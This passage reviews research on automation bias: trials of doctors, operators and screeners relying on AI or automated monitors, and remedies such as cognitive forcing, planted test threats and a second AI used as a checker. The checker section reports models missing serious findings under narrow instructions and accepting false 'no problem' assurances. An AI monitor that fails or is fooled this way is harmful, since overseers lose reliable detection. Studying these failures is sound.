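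Doctors benefited more from AI in later trials. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2025 trial found that doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and a 2026 trial found that doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether it gave its opinion before or after they did. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when the AI was the stronger partner. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the gap between today's models and an unaided doctor is probably wider.

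These trials tested the models' ordinary advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which the researchers planted errors. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. Half were offered the unaltered advice, and the other half were offered advice with errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all the harm occurred in the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about twice as much.

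Even doctors with training did clearly better with sound advice than with flawed advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good help rather than from being misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did include an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

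Many language-model tools now cite sources so that users can check the answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how this works with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer from a language-model system called CORA, along with extracts from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

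Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 of the 736 decisions from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Their choices depended strongly on whether they thought a source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought one did.

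The last comparison involves few cases. The researchers also did not assign the support at random, so a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the source. The result still matters for tools such as CAISO's Genie, which also cites its sources, because a citation protects the reviewer only if the reviewer can tell when it doesn't support the answer.

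### Ignoring good advice

Chanda and colleagues' figures also contain many cases of underreliance. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor kept the wrong answer in 61 of 171 cases (about 36%). When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor switched to CORA's answer in 17 of 48 cases (about 35%). Doctors were therefore about equally prone to both errors. Underreliance was more than three times as common because CORA was usually right, which gave doctors more chances to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one.

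Underreliance was also the more common error in an experiment with trivia players. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organised tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams, who chose their AI teammates from 16 systems. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, while wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. When one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed the other's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

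In the other part of the game, the AI could answer by itself unless the team muted it. Players had to decide without seeing its answer, much as an operator decides whether to leave an automatic system running. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving the AI on. But 73% of their decisions came after the best moment, often when the AI had already lost them points. The same teams could therefore underuse an AI's suggestions and still let it act on its own for too long.

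Overall, these teams did better than either people or AI alone, unlike the average pair in the meta-analysis. The organisers had chosen questions that were hard for people and AI in different ways, and the AI systems were not uniformly better than the players. The earlier calculations on shared errors suggest that these conditions favour teamwork.

Counting how often users follow bad advice and how often they ignore good advice is a poor guide to which error deserves more attention. A highly accurate monitor rarely gives bad advice, so even overly trusting users have far more chances to ignore good advice. The two errors also seldom do equal harm.

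### A simulated formaldehyde plant

A series of experiments by researchers in Turin and Dublin comes closer to a real control room than most. Their simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 alarms. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues divided 92 volunteers into four groups of 23. Group 1 had unsorted alarms and paper procedures. Group 2 had alarms sorted by priority, group 3 also had the procedures on screen, and group 4 had all of this plus advice from an AI system.

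Everyone faced three faults:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, so the operator has to set the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a slow backup and adjust a pump to limit the fall in pressure while it starts.
- A cooling fault threatens to overheat the reactor and sets off a flood of alarms. The operator has to keep the temperature under control for 18 minutes while a colleague makes the repair.

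The AI described in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) uses a probabilistic model based on the physics of the plant. The model checks for readings that don't fit together, such as a low nitrogen flow when the automatic control should be keeping it high. It then predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and picks the actions with the lowest expected cost. For the first fault, it recommends a flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error, narrows this to 5.6. If the second program's figure falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. The screen shows the fault, its likely consequences and a short list of steps.

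The AI helped with the two easier faults. Group 4 reacted faster, brought the pressure back sooner and had fewer alarms than group 3. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people without the AI and 25 with it on the same faults. People with the AI took manual control after an average of 107 seconds for the first fault, compared with 276 without it, and 63 seconds for the second, compared with 267. For the cooling fault, the averages were 117 seconds with the AI and 190 without it, but this difference was not significant.

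Faster reactions did not clearly mean fewer failures. Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference between groups 3 and 4 in the share of people who failed, for any of the three faults. Nearly everyone coped with the first fault anyway. In the alarm flood most people failed, and the paper's two statistical models disagree about whether the AI helped. These are their estimates of the chance of success:

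| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: unsorted alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| 2: sorted alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| 3: sorted alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| 4: the same as group 3, plus AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The Bayesian network ranks the AI group third, while the logistic regression ranks it first. The regression treats the group number as a scale with a single coefficient, so it will almost inevitably show a steady rise or fall from group 1 to group 4. The network is probably more reliable here because it can rank the groups in any order. With about 21 people in each of the last two groups, the gap between 36% and 31% amounts to one person, which suggests that the AI made no detectable difference in the flood.

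Sorting the alarms, a cheap change, seems to have helped more than the AI assistant. The failure rate in the flood was significantly lower in group 2 than in group 1 (p = 0.034). However, the researchers ran about 30 tests for each pair of groups, so one or two would come out significant by chance, and the result needs to be replicated.

The AI's most important drawback was that it reduced situation awareness. Mietkiewicz and colleagues asked participants at three points during each scenario what was happening and what they expected next. People with the AI did significantly worse overall, particularly on questions about monitoring and intervening. Yet in questionnaires after each scenario, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally. The group with the AI may therefore have understood less without realising it.

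Mietkiewicz and colleagues think that some participants relied too much on the AI, while those who worked through the written procedures took longer but learned more about the situation. Relying on the AI did no visible harm, because its advice was eventually correct. It first attributed the nitrogen failure to the control valve, but corrected the diagnosis about ten seconds later. None of the faults tested what participants would do if the advice stayed wrong, which is when they would have needed to understand the situation themselves.

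The effect on workload is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. People with the AI felt less frustrated, but their total workload scores did not differ significantly. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) later analysed body measurements from 41 participants. Those with the AI had smaller pupils during critical alarms, a sign of lower mental effort. Their pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance showed no significant differences.

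Some participants barely used the AI. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many preferred the on-screen procedures, and several didn't notice the AI's suggestions at first. Others tried to follow the AI and the procedures together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. Some turned to it only when they were short of time. A group average can therefore combine people who depended on the AI with people who ignored it.

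### How far the results carry over

Most participants in the formaldehyde plant experiment were master's students in chemical engineering with an hour of training on the simulator. Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that experienced operators might respond differently. Operators know their plant and might spot bad advice that a student would accept, but they also have routines that an assistant could disrupt.

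Fewer experiments have tested working professionals, but they give little reason to think that only students over-rely on aids. Besides the pilots, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulator, with an aid that predicted when two aircraft would come too close. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. The GridOptions evaluation involved real power grid operators but included no bad recommendations.

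Critics of laboratory studies can also object that the aids fail more often than real ones would. A hospital would not keep using software that was wrong about 30% of mammograms, and doctors would not want an adviser that was wrong in half of all cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a much more accurate aid, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 32 observations (0.6%), pathologists' accuracy fell after they saw the AI's prediction. Only 12 of these met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, equal to a tenth of the AI's 120 errors.

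The total harm depends heavily on the error rate. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of very experienced radiologists by about 37 percentage points. With 30% of suggestions wrong, that reduces overall accuracy by 11 points. If 2.3% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, the loss would be less than one point, which good suggestions could easily offset.

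People might not behave the same way at work as they do in the laboratory. Frequent failures in an experiment give people a reason to check the aid, which they would lack at work if they had not seen it fail for a year. In the 1993 experiment, changes in reliability kept people alert, so a laboratory with frequent failures could make people look more careful than they would be at work. The pathologists resisted most errors of a rare kind, which suggests that people can stay careful even when errors are rare. But they could examine the tissue themselves, which is easier than checking a three-month forecast of market stress.

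A low overall error rate is also less reassuring for a risk monitor than for a medical aid, because dangers are so rare that missing all of them would barely raise the rate. The important question is whether people notice the dangers that the monitor fails to flag, and experiments that average over many ordinary cases do not measure that.

Another weakness of these experiments is their low stakes. A real operator who makes a mistake could injure colleagues or lose a job, but a student who overheats a simulated reactor risks neither. Higher stakes might make people check the machine more, but they might also make people follow it because that is easier to defend. The pilot study only partly addresses this problem, since pilots held accountable in a simulator are still not putting passengers at risk.

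The tasks are often unrealistic in other ways. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use written cases or structured tasks, not a consultation that unfolds as the doctor talks to the patient. Operators and supervisors also gather information as a situation develops, and an early AI suggestion may affect what they look for. Vaccaro and colleagues add that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how people use AI outside the laboratory.

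These objections make it unwise to use a laboratory error rate in safety calculations for a control room. A grid company should not assume that its operators will catch 59% of the dangers its monitor misses because students did so in a flight simulator. The objections cast less doubt on the finding that an aid can make people miss things they would otherwise have noticed. Researchers have seen this with students, radiologists and air traffic controllers, and with aids ranging from simple gauge monitors to language models. An owner who claims that its experts are immune should have to show it by testing them on their own system with some unexpected failures.

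## Experiments on ways to reduce overreliance

Most remedies for overreliance are meant to make people examine the evidence themselves before they accept a machine's output. Nearly all of them take time or attention. They can also make people doubt a monitor so much that they ignore it when it is right.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think when they make a decision. Medicine and aviation used it before AI, in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) explains. A common version for AI advisers hides the advice until the person has made a first decision.

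Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. In the forcing designs, depending on the version, they had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

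When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary designs and 27% with forcing. People without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

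Over all the questions, however, forcing made almost no difference, with 57% correct compared with 56% without it. If people did much better when the AI was wrong, their accuracy when it was right probably fell slightly, from about 72% to 67% judging by the averages. That fall could be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the advice is wrong more than about one time in five. With a risk monitor, the loss would include true alarms that operators dismissed, so its owner would need to measure how forcing affects decisions both when the monitor is right and when it is wrong.

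Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between designs. On the strictest measure, which also required participants to choose the best replacement ingredient, the forcing designs clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work.

Later results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices, such as a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. People followed the chatbot 71.7% of the time with no warning and 53.7% when a warning appeared at the right moment. When the warning also required a written reply, they followed it 63.0% of the time, not significantly different from either figure. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and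 colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to protect people from biased AI advice about mental health emergencies.

Forcing people to pause may work better if it is done only when their trust in the AI is high. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that these selective pauses reduced inappropriate reliance and made people's final decisions more accurate. Showing an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds when trust was low did not reduce underreliance. To use selective pauses, a control room would need to track its operators' trust, which is hard to do without interrupting them.

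Forcing suits diagnosis and planning better than detection. An operator can write down a likely cause before opening the monitor's explanation, but cannot form an independent view before an alarm, because the alarm is itself the monitor's advice. Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of the 700 or so outage requests that CAISO receives every day would take nearly six hours of staff time. That might be acceptable for a nightly review, but operators could not wait 30 seconds on each alarm when 1,000 arrive in an hour.

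### Explanations and wording

An explanation should let the user spot faulty reasoning, but people often treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent and don't examine its content. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also got explanations. Participants using the ordinary designs still did far worse on the misleading questions than people with no AI. This shows that the explanations gave poor protection, but it doesn't show that they caused the harm, because no group saw suggestions without explanations.

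Other research suggests explanations can cause harm. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate a model's answers were. A fluent paragraph about why a transformer is overheating may therefore make an operator more confident in the diagnosis without improving it.

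Explanations are more useful when they make the AI's output easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which explanations reduced overreliance when verifying the output was easy compared with solving the task unaided. The weights in the BIS market monitor don't make its output easy to verify, whereas an explanation that names two open switches does if the operator can look them up in seconds.

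Designers can also leave part of the explanation for the user to complete. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. But both tasks are easy to check, so the result may not apply to financial forecasts.

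An even simpler change is to reword the AI's advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups sent the police more often to African-American or Muslim men. When the same advice was given as a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed unbiased. A monitor could similarly report that flow on a line is rising unusually fast, without recommending that the operator reduce output at the northern plant. The operator would then have to work out the remedy, which takes longer and may not be worth it when there are only minutes to act.

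### Confidence scores

A confidence score should help people decide when to check more carefully. For this to work, the score has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the alarms a monitor labels 80% likely turn out to be real. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that expressions of uncertainty change how much people rely on AI answers. It is less clear that people adjust their reliance in the right cases.

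One of the ordinary designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested showed a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure. People did no better with it than with the explanation alone. This is weak evidence against confidence scores in general, because the researchers used the design as a baseline and did not vary how well calibrated the score was.

Calibration is very hard to check when dangers are rare. The grid monitor in the earlier example gives about 91 alarms a year, of which 4% are real. Suppose it labels every alarm with a 4% probability. Even if that figure is exactly right, between one and eight of a year's alarms (1% to 9%) could easily be real. Ten years of alarms would only narrow the range to about 3% to 5%, and the grid would have changed by then.

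An accurate score can also encourage underreliance. Many operators would dismiss an alarm marked "4%", although with the costs assumed earlier, any probability above 1% justifies an alarm. Showing the threshold for action next to the probability might help, as might stating that the danger is now 90 times as likely as in an average hour.

### Training on the monitor's failures

Someone who has seen a monitor fail should be more likely to check it and have a better idea of where to look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as one possible way to reduce automation bias. Kim and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about an aid's limitations and errors helped people avoid both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found in 2015 that people may rely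 less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Training therefore needs to show what kinds of mistakes a monitor makes and how often, because showing only failures would probably teach operators to ignore it.

The recent evidence is mostly about warnings, which take far fewer resources than training. An earlier study by Vicente and Matute found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it, even though the mistakes were noticeable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that a warning reduced this effect. In *AI Watchdog*, people briefed in advance about manipulative tactics followed the chatbot at a rate of about 60%, compared with 71.7% for people without help. This difference was not quite statistically significant, with only 30 people in each group, and warnings at the moment of decision had a clearer effect.

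Medicine has tried teaching people about errors in their own thinking. In a randomised trial described in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals with such training made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases, but training in cognitive forcing did not reduce errors among medical students. Neither result involved AI. The doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored much lower when the AI's advice contained errors, so general instruction in critical evaluation is not enough. Practice with the monitor's known failures is more promising, but these studies did not test it on people who watch for rare dangers.

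### Planted threats

People often miss rare things even when no machine is involved. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

Airports respond by making threats seem less rare. Their X-ray machines insert stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of real luggage, a method called threat image projection. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that screeners learn from a message whether they caught or missed a planted item, and when they reported a threat in an image where the machine planted nothing. Many countries require the method. Under EU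 rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

The planted threats must look real, or screeners will learn to spot fakes instead of weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 planted images from a European airport. About a third of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Screeners at the airport caught 88% of planted threats, which may be higher than the share of real threats they catch.

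Laboratory experiments only partly support the idea. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets. Having two people search together, forcing slower responses and adding a different, more common target didn't help. The only method that worked was short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

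That side effect fits signal detection theory. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026), the bursts made people more willing to report a target, even after targets became rare again. They had in effect lowered their threshold for raising an alarm, without necessarily getting better at telling targets from non-targets. False feedback, which tells people they missed targets when they didn't, can have a similar effect, but an employer that used it for long would probably lose its staff's trust.

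Planted tests may also be no better than simpler precautions. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that screening with inserted test cases caught no more than having two people screen the images.

Most of this research concerns people searching without an automated detector. Maguire and Dunn came closer to a human-machine team. They evaluated planted threats for the FAA with a scanner that detects explosives automatically, and screeners had to separate dangerous bags from innocent ones that set off the alarm. To test for omission errors, a control room would need to plant a danger that the monitor is set not to flag, which could also show how often operators catch what the monitor misses. To test for commission errors, it would plant a false alarm that the other readings contradict. An airport can reveal the test before anyone opens the bag, but a grid operator might already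 have ordered a power station to change its output. The software would have to hold back any command until the operator knew the event was a test, or the company would have to run the tests on a simulator.

### A second AI as checker

A second AI can check every output without getting tired. The successful warnings in *AI Watchdog* came from a separate language model that monitored the chatbot. With these warnings, only 13% of people chose the worse and more expensive hotel, compared with 50% without them. However, the choice had no real consequences for participants, and most people in every group never flagged a manipulative message, so the warnings changed what people did without clearly helping them recognise manipulation. The checker was also less accurate during the experiment, agreeing with the script about 80% of the time, down from 92% when the researchers selected it.

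Language models can also fail to report a serious problem when their instructions focus on something else. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology cases, each describing a lump in the lung and a separate, life-threatening problem such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the life-threatening problem nearly every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the lump, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the lump, none of the models mentioned the other problem in any case.

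More capable models were not always better. In a smaller test with the two narrow instructions, GPT-5 omitted the danger in every valid answer and Gemini 2.5 Pro in nearly all, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96% of cases. The models were only following instructions, but an owner who sees a thorough answer to a narrow question may wrongly assume that the model would have mentioned anything serious. The narrow agents in CAISO's Genie could make the same kind of omission.

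Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original case descriptions and GPT-4o-mini's narrow reports, and asked it to flag any critical finding the reports had left out. Sonnet found the missing danger in all 24 cases. It had omitted about half of the dangers when given the narrow task itself, so the open-ended question probably mattered more than the change of model. Sonnet also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases with no hidden danger. At that rate, hourly checks of a power grid would produce about 1,100 false alerts a year, compared with 88 from the original monitor.

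Liu and Gao studied how language models use evidence from another program when looking for security flaws in code. They gave the models flawed functions and their corrected versions, along with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. Across eleven model configurations from four companies, false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy.

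The models often failed to check the claims they were given. For example, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it rejected about three quarters of both kinds. A claim that something is missing prompts the model to search for it, whereas a claim that everything is fine lets it skip the search. People make much the same mistake when they take a monitor's silence to mean that nothing is wrong. An AI checker that reads "no problem found" from the first monitor may therefore accept the output that most needs checking.

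Telling the models to be careful did not reliably solve this. An instruction to treat assurances as unverified raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws from 64% to 82% in one sample, but the gain in another was small and not significant. Having the model give a verdict before it saw the notes, a machine version of cognitive forcing, did little against false assurances. Adding a separate step to check each claim and list those contradicted by the code worked better. In a test planned in advance, this step raised detection from 54% to 66%. For a different model, qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not significant.

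A checker adds little if it fails in the same cases as the monitor, because the earlier calculations on shared errors also apply to two machines. A checker from another company may still share the monitor's errors, since models from all four companies in the code study tended to trust false assurances. Giving the checker a different question and different data probably helps more. In both studies, the checker could find the truth in the material it had, but a grid checker cannot do so if it receives the same faulty switch position as the monitor.

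A checker that corrects people can also affect how others see them. In an experiment with 157 participants, Kim and colleagues had a human adviser make a mistake while planning a student's courses. An AI's visible correction did not significantly reduce the loss of trust in the adviser, and it did not increase trust in the AI. Experts may therefore resist a checker whose corrections are visible to clients or managers.

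### How the remedies compare

Cognitive forcing has the best evidence of reducing overreliance on bad advice, although the later failures make its size and reliability uncertain. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, also rates both cognitive forcing and second opinions as helpful under experimental conditions. In order of the strength of the evidence, the remedies compare as follows:

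| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost | Tested with rare dangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Clear benefit in 2021, mixed results since | Time, and perhaps some good advice ignored | Slower responses did not help people find rare targets |
| Planted threats with feedback | Bursts of frequent targets improved detection | More false alarms | Yes, in visual search |
| Separate check by a second AI | Clear benefit for one code-auditing model; promising small test in radiology | Extra alerts to review | No |
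| Explanations | Help when checking is easy, can mislead otherwise | Reading time and false confidence | No |
| Training on failures | Warnings helped; results of training are mixed | Staff time and possible underreliance | No |
| Confidence scores | No added benefit in the 2021 experiment | Very hard to calibrate for rare events | No |

For a risk monitor, planted threats deserve more attention than their second place suggests, because they are the only remedy here with evidence of helping people find rare targets. But that evidence comes from people searching images, usually without an AI adviser, so a control room would have to test whether planted threats also help operators who have a monitor to rely on. The test would also need to last for months. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mainly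 evaluated cognitive forcing and similar strategies within single sessions, which are too short to show the complacency that can follow a quiet year.

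## Trials and observation of monitors in daily use

Records from real work can show how using a monitor for months or years affects people, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because much else changes at the same time. Monitoring in banks and air traffic control is closest to the job of a risk monitor, but medicine has better-designed studies.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks have to look for signs that customers are laundering money, and large banks use software for most of this work. HSBC monitors nearly a billion transactions a month, according to the financial technology site Finovate. Under the older method, staff write rules that tell the software what to flag, such as a run of cash deposits that each fall just below a reporting limit. An investigator then reviews each flagged case and decides whether the bank should send the authorities a suspicious activity report.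 In an article for Google Cloud, HSBC described its old rules as a one-size-fits-all approach that flagged many innocent transactions.

HSBC and Google developed a replacement that learns to recognise suspicious behaviour without a written rule for each kind, and HSBC began piloting it in 2021. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports that the bank found two to four times as much financial crime as before, with 60% fewer false positives. In *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O’Donogue, 2025), Nish Ranatunga, the bank's head of financial crime risk models, said the new system leads to more than twice as many suspicious activity reports as the old rules.

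How much this helps an investigator depends on how good the old alerts were. Suppose that 5 in every 100 were worth reporting. The new system would replace those 100 alerts with 10 to 20 good ones and 38 false ones, so precision, the share of alerts worth reporting, would rise from 5% to between 21% and 34%. With about half as many cases to review and a higher share worth reporting, investigators should be less tempted to close cases without reading them properly.

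However, these are HSBC's own figures for a system it helped to build, and other things may have changed between the two periods they compare. A suspicious activity report also records only a suspicion, and investigators may report more of the new alerts simply because they believe the alerts are better. The figures don't include a miss rate, because nobody knows how much laundering both the software and the staff miss. A bank could estimate that rate by having investigators review a random sample of accounts that the software had passed, although the sample would have to be large.

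Regulators see more of the failures. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) keeps a database of serious weaknesses in banks' defences against money laundering. In more than half of the submissions, improper use of compliance technology appears to have been at least partly to blame. The EBA also says that poor governance, too little oversight and a lack of in-house expertise have made it harder to use these tools successfully. Compliance technology covers much more than transaction monitoring, and a database of failures can't show how often banks use such tools well, but these findings do suggest that buying a good detector is easier than using it well.

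### An accounting firm that lost a skill

A bank that switches from rules to machine learning still has investigators who review cases every day. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in Northern Europe where software had taken over a task almost completely. For seven years the software had handled the accounts for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value over time. The task is difficult because the figures for tax often differ from those in the accounts. Uncorrected differences can add up over several years to a large error that is hard to trace.

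The firm then replaced the software with a less automated program to simplify its IT systems. The researchers were studying automation in general, but in their first interviews, in 2016, three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do the work without the old software. Staff had to relearn the work on the job, which was slow. The researchers returned several times up to 2020 and held 25 interviews in total with 16 people, including managers, the software's supplier and an official of the national association of accounting firms.

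They explain the loss as a vicious circle. As the accountants came to rely on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, practised the task less and checked the results less carefully. Their skill declined, which made them depend on the software even more. One accountant said that with automation you don't start to "contemplate the deep origin of things". The firm grew complacent too, and both staff and managers can fail to notice such a loss.

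This is much like what Bainbridge predicted for process plants. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because nobody had measured the accountants' skill before the software arrived, and they were describing the change from memory. Some of what felt like lost skill may have been the extra work of using a less automated system. The case is still a useful warning, because the problem came to light only after the software had gone. Control room operators who lost their monitor during a storm would not have the months that an accounting firm can spend relearning a task.

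The accountants had also stopped doing the task. But most monitors proposed for banks and grids leave the decision to a person, so any loss of skill there would probably be limited to noticing and diagnosing trouble.

### How air traffic controllers learn to use imperfect alerts

Air traffic controllers have worked with such monitors for years. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions with 12 controllers, averaging about an hour each, and with instructors at a training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, which is developing AI agents to manage aircraft.

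Each air traffic controller has to keep the aircraft in a sector of airspace a minimum distance apart. Software predicts when two aircraft will come too close and warns the controller. One controller said at least half of the conflicts a tool pointed out were never real, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another said a tool was "spot on" 90% of the time but had to be used with caution in situations where it had caught the controller out before.

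Procter and Rouncefield call this pattern a trust contour. Controllers learn where a tool is reliable and where it isn't, and keep revising that judgment as they use it, rather than trusting or distrusting the tool as a whole. They also get tips about what a tool is good for from colleagues in their watch, the group that works the same shifts. Different watches use the same tools in different ways.

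If one watch has learned to ignore a certain kind of alert and another hasn't, they are different human-machine teams even though they use the same software, so a trial of the monitor with one watch may be weak evidence about the other. Replacing half the members of a watch could also make the team perform worse without any change to the software.

Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfect, as long as controllers can tell when to doubt it. That is plausible, but the study did not measure how often controllers dismissed true alerts or missed conflicts that the software had failed to predict. The controllers' examples are also mostly of false alerts. It is much harder to learn which dangers a monitor tends to miss, because each lesson requires someone to notice a danger that the monitor missed.

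Air traffic controllers are well placed to learn from alerts because they see many of them, can compare each one with the radar display and often know within minutes whether the two aircraft would have come too close. A grid operator who checks line loads gets similar practice with everyday overloads. A financial supervisor with a three-month forecast of market stress might see only a handful of alarms in a career and never find out which were right.

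### Breast screening in Sweden

A controlled trial is needed to show whether a monitor improves results, although observation can show how people use it. In the best trial so far, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

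Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, AI first estimated the risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas to help them. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years:

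| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team's miss rate fell from about 26% to 20% without more false alarms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. This is much stronger evidence than a bank's year-to-year comparison, because the women were randomly assigned to get AI or not.

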